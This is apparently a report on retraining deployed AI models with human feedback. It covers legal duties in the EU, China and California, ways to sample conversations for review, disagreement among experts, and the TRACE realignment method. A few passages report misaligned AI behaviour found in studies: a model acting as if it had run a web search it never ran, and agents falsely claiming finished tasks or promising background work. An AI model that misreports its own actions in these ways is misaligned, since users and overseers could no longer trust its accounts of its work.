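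None of the four rules requires a company to retrain its model in response to a failure. The EU regulation comes close in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at its start. The recital lists "refusal training" among possible safeguards, along with filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection, and says providers should correct misuse that they observe or that others report. Article 11 of the Chinese measures comes closer to requiring retraining. Under it, providers that train models must routinely inspect and regularly update their training data, and keep improving the service. But following Article 11 would not establish whether new preference pairs reduce the forbidden behaviour. The EU recital calls for safeguards that "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the forbidden images, which providers can demonstrate only through tests.

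The penalties give companies very different reasons to pay for retraining. In China, fines under the measures are capped at RMB 200,000 (about $30,000), far less than the $500,000 Lambert gives for a small contract for human judgements. The authorities can also order a company to stop the service. California's penalties run up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, so a single violation affecting a hundred children could cost a company $500,000, as much as the contract.

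### Duties to watch a released system

Article 72 of the AI Act, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers* (2024), requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check whether it still complies with the Act. High-risk systems include AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for certain uses in fields such as employment and education. The provider is normally the company that developed the system, though the organisations using it may supply the data. The bank's assistant probably isn't high-risk while it only explains how to get debt advice, but it probably would be if it began to assess whether customers could repay a loan.

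Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities, including deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers usually have up to 15 days to report after learning of an incident, or 10 days if someone has died. Under Article 20, a provider that finds its system no longer complies must correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system. Retraining is one way to correct a system, but it takes longer than disabling it.

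The July 2026 amendments postponed most of this. The requirements for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 in fields such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The reasons given in the amending regulation are late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Providers probably do not have to run an Article 72 monitoring system in December 2026, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the postponed chapter, and until those rules apply, Articles 72 and 73 cover no systems. One could argue that the two articles already apply, since they are in a different chapter from the one with the new dates.

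The makers of the most powerful general-purpose models are an exception. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required them to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models.

The transition rules may discourage retraining. Under Article 111, a private company's high-risk system that is already on the market when the Act's requirements for it take effect is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. A provider could therefore avoid these requirements by leaving an old model unchanged. It is unclear whether a round of RLHF counts as a significant design change.

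Starting in July 2027, operators of companion chatbots in California must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. That number will be a poor measure of failure because it rises both when more users are in distress and when detection improves, and it leaves out cases the system missed. SB 1119 may produce more useful evidence, since it requires operators to give outsiders a way to report incidents that put children at risk.

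### When a retrained model needs a new review

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to undergo a conformity assessment before sale, and Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" (myctrl.tools, *Article 43.4*). According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), Article 3 defines a change as substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

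Whether an update can go out or has to wait therefore depends on whether the provider planned it. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) states explicitly that changes the provider determined in advance and documented are not substantial modifications. It is doubtful whether continuous RLHF counts as this kind of learning, because Recital 128 describes such systems as "automatically adapting" how they work, whereas in continuous RLHF people choose the data and approve each release. A team that retrains in batches would be safer relying on the definition of substantial modification in Article 3, which excludes any change foreseen in the first assessment.

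Nobody yet knows how specific the plan has to be. CERRE, a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, lists "post-training on new human feedback" among the changes that could alter a system's risks. In one of its examples, an employer regularly retrains a recruitment tool on the latest twelve months of applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups. CERRE leaves open whether that is routine maintenance or a substantial modification, and in June 2026 the AI Office was still writing its guidelines. CERRE also notes that providers can choose how broad to make the original risk assessment. But changes have to stay within the limits of that assessment, so a plan that only mentions improving the model with feedback would probably not be enough.

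Article 15 separately requires providers of systems that keep learning to build them so that biased outputs do not become input for later operation, or at least to reduce that risk as far as possible. For example, if the employer interviews only the applicants whom the recruitment tool ranks highly, it never learns how well the others would have done, and retraining the tool on the results confirms the original ranking.

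The US has a more developed procedure for medical devices. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The plan should describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and validate them, and their likely impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The current guidance, dated August 2025, consists of recommendations, but Congress wrote such plans into statute in 2022.

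Suppose the FDA has cleared an assistant that reads messages from patients recovering from surgery and marks each one as urgent or routine for a nurse. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it every quarter on new messages that nurses have labelled. Each new version must catch at least 95% of the urgent messages in a locked test set, and at least 93% in every age group. Four updates would fare differently:

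- Patients begin to describe their symptoms in new ways, and the manufacturer retrains the assistant on recent messages. The new version catches 96% of urgent messages overall and 94% in its weakest age group. It can ship under the plan.
- Another version also catches 96% overall but only 91% among patients over 80. It fails the plan's own test, so the manufacturer has to improve it or keep the old one.
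- The manufacturer teaches the assistant to suggest changes in painkiller doses. This is a new function with new risks, and it needs a new review.
- Surgeons lower the temperature at which a fever counts as urgent from 38.5°C to 38°C. The data and training method are the same as before, but the standard is different. Unless the plan provided for changes in clinical guidelines, the manufacturer should expect to need a new review.

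In the last case the locked test set would also be out of date. It would count an alert at 38.2°C as a false alarm, so the manufacturer would have to relabel the test set before it could tell whether the new version was better. Advance plans suit input drift, where a company can describe the kind of change long before it knows the details, but they are much less helpful when the rules change in a way nobody foresaw.

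An approved plan also covers only one system. CERRE describes a hospital where an AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and passes the score to other systems, including one that sets alarm thresholds on the ward. The provider recalibrates the first system under its plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system has not been modified, but it now receives scores that differ from those its provider tested it on, and it may miss patients who are getting worse. A release gate that tests only the retrained model would pass this update.

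SB 1119 has no exemption for planned changes. An operator must assess the risks to children before releasing a "substantially modified" companion chatbot, meaning one with an update that materially changes its functionality or performance. An update designed to remove flattery would presumably qualify. If the assessment finds an increased risk, the operator also needs an independent audit before release, although companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032. Meta would have to decide whether each new version of its AI characters' model was a material change. One assessment can cover several comparable chatbots, so large operators may be able to use the same one for multiple products, but assessing weekly releases would still be awkward.

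A/B tests raise a similar difficulty in the EU. The AI Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions, and CERRE considers it unclear whether A/B tests count as real-world testing. Article 60 regulates real-world tests of high-risk systems, but CERRE finds no equivalent for other systems. If regulators took a strict view, a company might have to complete its legal checks on an update before running the A/B test meant to show whether the update works.

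### Conversations a company may not train on

Retraining also requires the right to use the conversations. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any conversation that can be linked to an identifiable person. The company needs a legal basis for using it, such as the user's consent or a legitimate interest that the user's rights do not override. It must also check that training is compatible with the purpose it collected the data for. Conversations about health, religion or sexual orientation have stronger protection, and using them often requires explicit consent. The bank replaced a name and card number with placeholders, but the GDPR still applies if the bank can still work out whose conversation it is.

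The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act widen an exception so that providers and users of any AI system may process such sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A bank could use the exception to check whether its assistant gave worse answers to customers of one religion. The exception doesn't cover general improvements to the model.

In China, providers of companion services need separate consent before they train on sensitive personal information in users' chats. An earlier draft would have required consent for chat data in general, according to CADE's *China moves to tighten rules on using chat logs to train AI*. The final rule is less restrictive, but it still limits training on the conversations in which a companion's mistakes can do the most damage. Someone describing an illness or a breakdown is more likely to reveal sensitive information than someone asking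 for a film recommendation.

From July 2027, California will let operators use a child's personal information only as far as necessary to provide or maintain a service the child requested, to protect safety, security or the integrity of the service, or to meet legal obligations. Retraining a companion chatbot to stop it encouraging self-harm would fit the safety purpose, but making it more entertaining would be harder to defend. An operator may skip age checks if it gives all users the children's protections, in which case the same data limits apply to adults' conversations.

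Some rules require companies to keep conversations, while others let users have them deleted. SB 1119 requires operators to keep records of some conversations about self-harm for at least three years, though permission to store a conversation doesn't automatically include permission to train on it. The Chinese measures give users a way to delete their chat history, and the GDPR gives people a right to erasure in many circumstances. Deletion can remove useful training data, since Meta's tests suggested that old preference pairs remained valuable while annotation guidelines stayed the same. It can also affect the release gate. If the customer from 3 March asked the bank to erase the conversation, the bank would probably have to rebuild its permanent test around an invented customer. Removing the conversation's influence from a model already trained on it would be much harder.

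Contracts further limit the data available for retraining. In 2025, the standard commercial terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic ruled out training on business customers' data unless the customer agreed. Under such terms, a supplier that retrains a general model relies mostly on consumer data and sees few of the failures that occur inside banks, hospitals and law firms. A bank can still collect examples of the model's failures and use them to adapt its own version, if its contracts and privacy notices permit that, but the supplier's next model won't be trained on those examples.

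These exclusions distort the sample when the people left out have different problems from those who remain. In the earlier example, the bank's assistant gave forbidden advice in 40 of 200,000 daily conversations, or 0.02%. Suppose 70% of all customers let the bank train on their conversations, but only 35% of those who received the forbidden advice do, because people in debt are more guarded about their data. The bank can then use 140,000 conversations, of which 14 contain the failure. That is 0.01%, so the problem looks half as common as it is. Collecting conversations for longer would produce more examples but would not correct the rate.

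The bank can correct the rate if the law allows staff to review a random sample of all conversations for safety without using them for training. For training data, compliance officers could invent conversations with the same fault. The customers in these conversations will probably mention the missed payment in the first line, while real customers may bring it up only after several questions about something else.

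## Experiments on which conversations to review and who should judge them

Suppose a company may use a million conversations a day, its assistant gives a bad answer in 0.1% of them, and its experts can read 500 a day. If the company picks the 500 at random, the experts will find an average of one bad answer every two days, and collecting 300 examples for retraining will take more than a year and a half. The company therefore has to choose more carefully which conversations people read, and it may need some judgements from AI models or users.

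### Ways to draw a sample

Uniform sampling gives every conversation the same chance of being reviewed. It is the simplest way to measure how often the assistant fails, and it can reveal failures nobody thought to look for. Stratified sampling divides conversations into groups, such as languages or topics, and takes a set number from each so that small groups get enough attention.

A company can also review conversations that end in a complaint, a thumbs-down or a request for a human adviser. This takes little effort, but it only finds failures that users notice and object to, so it would have missed the bank's loan offer.

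Another method selects cases where the reward model is unsure because it scores two answers almost equally, or where two AI judges disagree. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), a reward model that needs little compute passed its least certain comparisons to a stronger language model, which worked better than passing on comparisons at random. The paper suggests that people could judge such cases too. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that choosing the most informative pairs required substantially fewer human judgements than pairing answers at random. But selecting uncertain cases can miss those where a model is confident and wrong. For example, the bank's old reward model did not become less sure of the loan offer when the rule took effect.

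### What triage finds and what it misses

Triage can go through all million conversations. Suppose the triage model catches 80% of the bad answers and raises a false alarm on 1% of the good ones:

| | Bad answers | Good answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 9,990 | 10,790 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 989,010 | 989,210 |

About 7.4% of the flagged conversations are bad, so 500 drawn from them contain about 37 bad answers, 74 times as many as a uniform sample of the same size.

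The experts never see the other 200 bad answers, which are unlikely to be a random fifth of the failures. At the bank, these might be answers to customers who mention a missed payment only indirectly. If the bank retrains the assistant and the triage model only on what the experts read, neither will train on these conversations. The share of bad answers among flagged conversations may still fall, and the bank could mistake that for success.

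The company therefore has to keep reading some unflagged conversations. If the experts read 400 flagged and 100 unflagged ones, they will find about 30 bad answers. That is 6% of what they read, or 60 times the true rate. To correct for this, the company can weight each bad answer by the inverse of p, the probability of selecting that conversation:

estimated number of bad answers = sum, over the bad answers found, of 1 / p

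In this example, a flagged conversation has a 400 in 10,790 chance of selection, or about 1 in 27. A bad one therefore counts as 27 if the experts find it and 0 if they don't, which averages out at 1. Together, the bad flagged conversations add about 800 to the estimate. An unflagged conversation has a 100 in 989,210 chance of selection, so a bad one counts as 9,892 if the experts find it. They find one on about 2% of days, which adds 200 to the average. The estimate therefore averages 1,000, which is correct. This only works if every conversation has some chance of selection, so the sampling rule in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) sets a minimum probability.

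A single day's estimate is poor, however, because it is usually about 800 and occasionally jumps to about 10,700. Even if the experts read 3,000 unflagged conversations over a month and found no failures, the company could conclude with 95% confidence only that triage was missing fewer than about 1,000 bad answers a day. It would do better to divide the unflagged traffic by triage score. If 150 of the 200 missed answers are among the 50,000 conversations with the next-highest scores, reading 80 of those a day would find a missed failure about every four days. The other 20 daily readings could come from the rest of the unflagged traffic.

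### Testing new models on old conversations

A company can also look for failures before release by having a new model answer conversations that people had with an older one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tried this. OpenAI took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next answer. An AI judge then graded the answers for known kinds of misbehaviour, and OpenAI used the resulting rates to forecast the new model's behaviour after release. The sample left out business customers and users who did not allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models.

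Outsiders can't access these conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether WildChat could replace them. The researchers randomly sampled about 100,000 WildChat conversations, which date from April 2023 to May 2024. They had five newer OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, each write new final answers for these conversations. A judge based on GPT-5 Thinking checked the answers for 19 kinds of failure, including sexual content, fabricated facts and lies about using tools. The researchers then compared the results with failure rates in each model's production traffic.

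The WildChat forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three on average, and 95% of them were within a factor of 11. If a failure appears 10 times per 100,000 WildChat answers, the production rate might typically be anywhere from 3 to 30. Some failures were about 10,000 times as common as others, so even forecasts this imprecise can tell common failures from rare ones. The test also reproduced "calculator hacking", a fault that first appeared in GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web search tool as a calculator and behaved as if it had run a search. GPT-5.1 did this about as often on WildChat prompts as in production. Comparing models was harder. According to Williams and colleagues, WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

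Forecasts based on WildChat had errors about 37 times larger for six kinds of failure than for the others. Sheahan and Carroll associate these six with agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. The six include false claims to have finished a task and promises to keep working in the background. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample had only one or two user messages, and few resembled work with tools. The bank could use this kind of test for an assistant that answers questions, but it would need other data for one that moves money.

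The same AI judge graded both the WildChat answers and the production traffic. Any failure it fails to detect would be left out of both rates, so their agreement doesn't show that either is correct.

For three of the models, Williams and colleagues found that forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75 when based on recent production conversations and 2.44 when based on WildChat. But their forecast for GPT-5.4 was no better overall than assuming that every failure would be as common as it had been with the previous model. It was better than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The largest error was for calculator hacking, where the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and the actual rate was 35.2.

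The researchers attribute most of the largest errors to differences between their test software and the live product. Without those differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that, for ordinary chat, input drift between releases distorts forecasts less than an unrealistic test does. It is weak evidence about failures too rare to appear in the sample. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not show up in a sample of a million. For these, the researchers suggest stratified sampling with a correction for conversations' unequal chances of being selected.

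### Dividing the judging between people and AI

AI models can label preference pairs much more cheaply than people, but they make mistakes. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) aims to have people review only the pairs the AI got wrong. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model is trained on those labels. The researchers then rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label. They keep the labels at the top. At the very bottom, where the reward model strongly contradicts GPT-4o, they reverse the labels without human review. People judge the pairs just above that. The next reward model is trained on a cleaned-up dataset in which each human label counts several times, and the process repeats.

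The researchers tested this on the chat comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected and on summaries of Reddit posts. With people labelling 6% of the chat pairs, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. With people labelling 7% of the summary pairs, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. The researchers then had the reward models label the full datasets, trained language models on the results and measured how often those models' answers beat the starting model's:

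| Source of labels | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing the right pairs for humans to label clearly helped more than choosing pairs at random. The human labels were also essential, because without them the reward model's accuracy stayed near 75% after five rounds. The apparent advantage over fully human labelling is less certain, because another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged which answers were better.

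The method relies on the AI labelling the easy cases correctly. If the bank's AI labeller had not been given the new rule, it would consistently prefer the loan offer. The reward model would learn that preference, and the wrong labels would end up at the top of the ranking, where people rarely look. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people check a sample from the top, less than 0.1% of the data, and rewriting the AI's instructions if agreement is low. The bank should include customers in arrears in this sample.

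*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives its AI labellers nearly the same guidelines as its human annotators, along with up to eight examples from a trusted set of labelled pairs. When a rule changed, a company using this approach would have to update the examples as well as the guidelines. Otherwise the AI might receive a new rule with examples that contradicted it.

A company also needs to decide whether an AI labeller is good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a test for cases where a single expert has labelled some examples and someone else must label the rest. The test checks whether the AI's labels are closer to the expert's than a non-expert's labels are. This is a sensible standard for the bank, which would probably hire outside workers if it didn't use AI.

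### Learning from users' replies

Users also judge answers, often by asking for something different. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2025) classified the user messages in WildChat. They found that in 26.5% of them the user tried a request again with some feedback, such as asking for more detail, while only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. One of their methods has the model rewrite an answer using the feedback and pairs the rewrite, marked as better, with the original answer. Ten people compared a small Llama model trained on such pairs with the same model before this training, and preferred the trained model's answers 72.6% of the time.

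Most of the gain depended on filtering. In a test where an AI judge imitated users' ratings, training on unfiltered pairs added 2.5 points and training on filtered pairs added 23.4. The filter used reward models to remove pairs of low overall quality and pairs whose rewrite scored lower than the original. The method therefore relied on users to suggest changes and on reward model scores to determine whether the changes were improvements. The experiment was also somewhat artificial. The users had been responding to ChatGPT, but the researchers replaced its answers with Llama's, so some feedback probably concerned faults that the new answers didn't have.

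In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model directly on users' reactions, without preference pairs from annotators. Their AI classifier found no explicit feedback in 82% of WildChat follow-up messages, negative feedback in 17% and positive feedback in 1%. The Meta figures imply that about 36% of follow-ups were retries with feedback, so the measured amount depends heavily on what the classifier counts as feedback. After removing unclear cases, Peng and colleagues had about 186,000 examples. The resulting reward model did about as well as conventional ones on several standard tests.

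Refusals caused the most serious problem. Users often complained when a model correctly refused a sensitive request, and the researchers had another AI model find and correct about 572 of these unfair complaints. Without the corrections, a smaller version of the reward model favored refusals on fewer sensitive requests (28.5%, down from 90.4%) and helpful answers on more harmless ones (97.0%, up from 72.0%). The unfair complaints made up only about 0.3% of the data, but they lowered the model's scores for refusals in general.

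Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found the same bias in praise. Users tended to praise models for complying with improper requests, and some used praise to coax a model into doing more. The researchers also had a stronger model rewrite answers in response to users' complaints, then trained small models, including Vicuna, to imitate the rewrites. With WildChat data, this raised Vicuna's score from 6.09 to 6.86 on a test of short, hand-written questions, but its score on longer requests from real users fell from 26.0 to 23.4. Training it instead on the stronger model's answers to randomly chosen messages, without feedback, raised that score to 28.7.

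Part of the gap may exist because Liu and colleagues did not filter their rewrites as the Meta team did, and because they trained by imitation, which Jin and colleagues found less effective than preference training. A complaint may also describe something the user wanted but never stated, and a model that learns from it could become worse at following clear instructions.

Simpler user signals can be worse. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), a system that favoured messages likely to get a reply produced controversial messages more often than any other method tested. A signal that combined conversation length with the user's joy cut the share of controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%.

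User behaviour is a better guide when users know the right answer and are affected by the result. *Echo* (Dong, Liang et al., 2026) describes a code-completion tool used by developers at Tencent Cloud. The tool suggests code at the cursor, and the system records the text before and after it. Once the developer moves on, the system treats the code between those two passages as the correct answer for training. A language model trims this code to the length of a useful suggestion, and further checks remove errors, passwords and other unsuitable material. The researchers then train the tool to predict the developer's code, using supervised learning instead of preference pairs.

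Over five months, the share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside users, it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%. These are large gains in real use, but the internal figures compare different months. During that time the team kept improving its data pipeline, and the developers' projects may have changed. The final code may be a temporary hack and not the best solution, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge, but developers usually find out when code doesn't run.

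### How far experts agree

Advocates of continuous RLHF usually want experts to judge the ambiguous and risky cases, which assumes that experts can settle them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined 29,511 cases from a set of health conversations used to test AI. In each case, doctors, usually two, judged whether an answer met a particular criterion. They disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Because 77% of the verdicts were positive, two doctors answering at random in that proportion would have disagreed on about 35%. The doctors' agreement was only about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

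Doctors mostly agreed on answers that were clearly good or bad and disagreed on borderline ones. This is partly true by definition, but other research shows the same pattern. Pathologists examining breast biopsies agreed in 75.3% of cases overall but in only 48% of borderline ones. When pathologists looked at the same borderline samples again, they repeated their own verdict only 53% of the time. A triage system that passes on only difficult cases will therefore send experts the cases they judge least reliably.

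Hiring different doctors would probably not help much, since the identity of the doctor explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing information mattered more. Doctors disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was unclear, compared with 13.2% of cases without such uncertainty. Uncertainty in the medicine itself made almost no difference, with doctors disagreeing on 13.4% of those cases. But these kinds of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and the researchers could not account for most of the rest.

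Experts in mental health may agree even less. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained three psychiatrists for 90 minutes, then had them rate eight qualities of 360 AI answers to invented messages. Reliability ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, on a scale where 1 means that the ratings differ only because the answers do. Researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed especially about answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations.

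Interviews showed that some of the disagreement was principled. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 out of 5 for explaining the AI's limits, because those answers did not explicitly remind users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

Asking for comparisons instead of ratings removes some of these differences, because a strict reviewer who takes a point off every answer still prefers the same answer. But a reviewer who gives nearly every answer the same score can't say much about which is better. In *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026), experts choosing between counselling replies showed close to chance agreement for every model tested.

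Narrower questions may help reviewers agree. The two experts in *What Users Cannot See* (2026) agreed well on how much a reply soothed the user (0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement) and how much it helped the user see the situation differently (0.69). Their agreement doesn't show whether soothing was the right response.

Even rare mistakes by experts matter when bad answers are rare. If experts wrongly reject 2% of good answers, a uniform sample of 500 will contain about 10 false failures and 0.5 real ones on average, and the estimated failure rate will be about 2% instead of 0.1%. Weighting by selection probability cannot correct this error. In the sample of 500 flagged conversations, experts would find about 37 real failures and 9 false ones. A second expert could check all 46 much faster than the first expert reviewed the 500, but this would only help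 if the two experts did not make the same mistakes.

### What to do when experts disagree

A company can only discover disagreements if more than one person judges the same case. But *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that with a large budget, it can be better to label more cases than to relabel the same ones. With 500 readings a day, the company could give 50 conversations to two experts each and have another 400 read once.

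If reviewers disagree because they lack information, the company should give them the earlier conversation or the documents the assistant used. If one of them overlooked something, they can discuss the case or let a senior colleague decide. This process, called adjudication, works well when the disagreement is about a fact, such as when one compliance officer didn't notice that a customer had already paid off the arrears.

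Sometimes both views are reasonable, and the company may want to keep the spread of opinion. Suppose three of five officers prefer answer A to answer B. A majority vote would treat this pair as if all five had agreed. The reward model could instead learn from the actual split by minimising

loss = −0.6 × log P − 0.4 × log(1 − P)

where P is the predicted probability that a person prefers A. The loss is lowest when P is 0.6, which corresponds to a gap of 0.41 points between the two scores. With a unanimous vote, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training pushes the scores further apart. Jafari and colleagues favour methods that preserve disagreement, because an average of the psychiatrists' ratings may not match any psychiatrist's standard. This makes sense for matters such as tone. But the assistant still has to give each customer one answer, and a 60% preference doesn't establish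 whether that answer is legal.

When experts interpret a rule differently, the company should rewrite its policy. The bank's officers might disagree about whether "We can look at a loan once you have caught up" counts as suggesting new borrowing. More votes won't settle that, so the head of compliance has to decide, after asking the regulator if necessary, and add the decision to the policy with an example. Similarly, a company could decide whether its chatbot must always remind people that it is an AI. The psychiatrists might still disagree about what is best, but they could easily agree on whether an answer followed the policy.

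Better wording of the criteria will not remove most disagreements. In the HealthBench data, the criterion doctors applied explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in how much they disagreed.

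## Experiments on retraining a model after its rules change

RLHF can't train a model directly on a written policy. After the head of compliance decides what a new lending rule means, someone has to turn the page of rules into hundreds of preference pairs to train the assistant.

### From a rule to preference pairs

Staff first settle any ambiguous wording in the rule. The bank's rule covers customers who have missed a payment, so they must decide whether that includes a payment that arrived two days late. They must also decide what the assistant may tell a customer in arrears who asks directly what a loan would cost. They then write the rubric. An answer must offer no credit, mention free debt advice, and deal with the rest of the customer's message. The last requirement prevents an assistant from passing by refusing to discuss money at all.

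Staff next look for prompts where the rule changes the right answer. They can search the logs for mentions of arrears, search the old preference pairs, and write extra prompts for rare situations. An expert then selects or writes a better and a worse answer to each prompt, and a second expert checks the pair against the rubric without seeing which answer the first expert preferred.

A project based in Qatar tried most of these steps on a much larger body of rules. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to answer in line with a framework drawn from Islamic ethics, theology and law. The framework required answers, for example, to separate facts from moral judgements and to distinguish views that most scholars share from minority views, but it did not set a position on every question.

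Seven experts in three teams worked on the data for about a year. They typed questions into a tool that showed answers from three models side by side, and rated each answer great, acceptable or unacceptable. They kept only questions on which at least one model had failed. For each of these, they wrote a good answer, edited a model's answer or, in about a fifth of cases, used one unchanged, which produced 2,782 example answers. The software then paired each accepted answer with the answers to the same question that had been rated unacceptable, which produced 5,386 preference pairs without a separate round of labelling. The teams reviewed each other's work and dropped a few cases on which they could not agree.

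The researchers then trained three versions of a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. All three had the same general training. One was also trained on the new example answers, and another on both those answers and the new preference pairs. The new material made up only about 0.1% of all example answers and 3% of all preference pairs. The three team leads compared the models' answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model had produced each answer.

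| Comparison (A against B) | A better | B better | Tie | Both failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General training against added examples | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| General training against added examples and pairs | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
| Added examples against added examples and pairs | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

The example answers made a clear difference, but the preference pairs added so little that chance could explain it. This is a problem for continuous RLHF, which relies on preference pairs. One likely reason for the small effect is that an expert had written the preferred answer in 91% of the pairs, so the model had usually learned from that answer already. Also, most of the rejected answers probably came from models other than the one being trained, and pairs tend to help more when they contain on-policy data.

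Even the larger gain should be discounted somewhat. The judges had helped design the framework. Each preferred the newly trained models overall, but they agreed on individual questions only slightly more often than chance. Answers from the model with added examples averaged 340 words, against 152 for the model without them, and longer answers tended to win. Some of that length was intended, because the framework calls for explanation. The model had also never been trained on a conflicting framework, and teaching a new framework is easier than replacing a rule the model has already learned.

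### Sorting old pairs under a new rule

A year of expert labelling is too slow for a company with 80 days' notice of a new law. TRACE, a method presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, avoids new labelling by reusing old preference pairs. Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2025) assume in *The Realignment Problem* that the company still has these pairs and can state its new policy clearly. A stronger language model, GPT-4o in their experiments, judges whether each answer in an old pair complies with the new policy.

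What happens to a pair depends on those two verdicts. Here are three invented pairs from the bank's archive, all judged before 1 March:

- A customer who has missed a card payment asks what to do. The chosen answer offers a personal loan, and the rejected one recommends a free debt adviser. Only the rejected answer complies with the new rule, so TRACE inverts the pair.
- A customer in arrears asks how to pay for a car repair. The chosen answer suggests an overdraft, and the rejected one suggests a cash advance on a credit card. Both now break the rule, so TRACE makes both less likely. The paper calls this "punish".
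- A customer with no arrears asks what a £5,000 loan would cost. The chosen answer gives the monthly payment and the total interest, and the rejected one gives only the monthly payment. The chosen answer still complies, so TRACE keeps the pair.

The bank can't swap the labels every time the previously preferred response breaks the new rule. In the car repair example, that would train the assistant to recommend cash advances.

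Each group has its own loss. For an answer y, let

s(y) = β × (log-probability of y under the model in training − log-probability of y under the old model)

where β is a constant, as in DPO. Before training, s is 0 for every answer. It rises as the model becomes more likely to write y and falls as it becomes less likely. The losses are

invert: −log σ(s(old loser) − s(old winner))

punish: −log σ(−s(old winner)) − log σ(−s(old loser))

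keep: KL divergence between the old model and the model in training, on the old winner

The first loss is DPO's loss with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. It starts at 0.69 and drops to 0.13 if training raises s by 1 for the debt adviser answer and lowers it by 1 for the loan answer. The punish loss starts at 1.39 and falls to 0.63 once s is −1 for both the overdraft and cash advance answers. The keep loss starts at 0 and grows if the model's predictions for the answer about loan costs move away from the old model's.

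The punish loss trains the model on what not to write without showing it what to write instead. A model that stops recommending overdrafts and cash advances might start recommending store cards. TRACE therefore has an optional step in which a language model writes an answer that complies with the policy. The method then makes a new pair with that answer as the winner and the old winner as the loser.

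TRACE also gives each conflicting pair a weight, w. It calculates the direction in which the pair would push the model's parameters and compares this with the direction from a small reference batch that follows the new policy. Pairs that push the same way count for more. In the conference version, which Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues set out in *TRACE* (2026), pairs that push the opposite way count for nothing. Training minimises

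sum over inverted and punished pairs of (w × loss) + α × sum over kept pairs of keep loss

where α sets how strongly the kept pairs hold the model in place.

TRACE checks only whether an answer complies with the rules, so it can't account for a change in which of two permitted answers is better. If the bank adopted a style guide that favoured short answers without forbidding long ones, TRACE would keep every pair in which people had chosen the longer answer.

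### How well TRACE worked

The researchers tested TRACE on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their main data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public set of preference pairs about safety. The old policy treated 19 kinds of harmful content as violations. The researchers invented a new policy that allowed some of this content for purposes such as education or therapy and required answers to admit uncertainty. Under the old policy, one model refused to help a user with severe anxiety. After retraining with TRACE, it suggested breathing exercises, talking to friends and seeing a professional.

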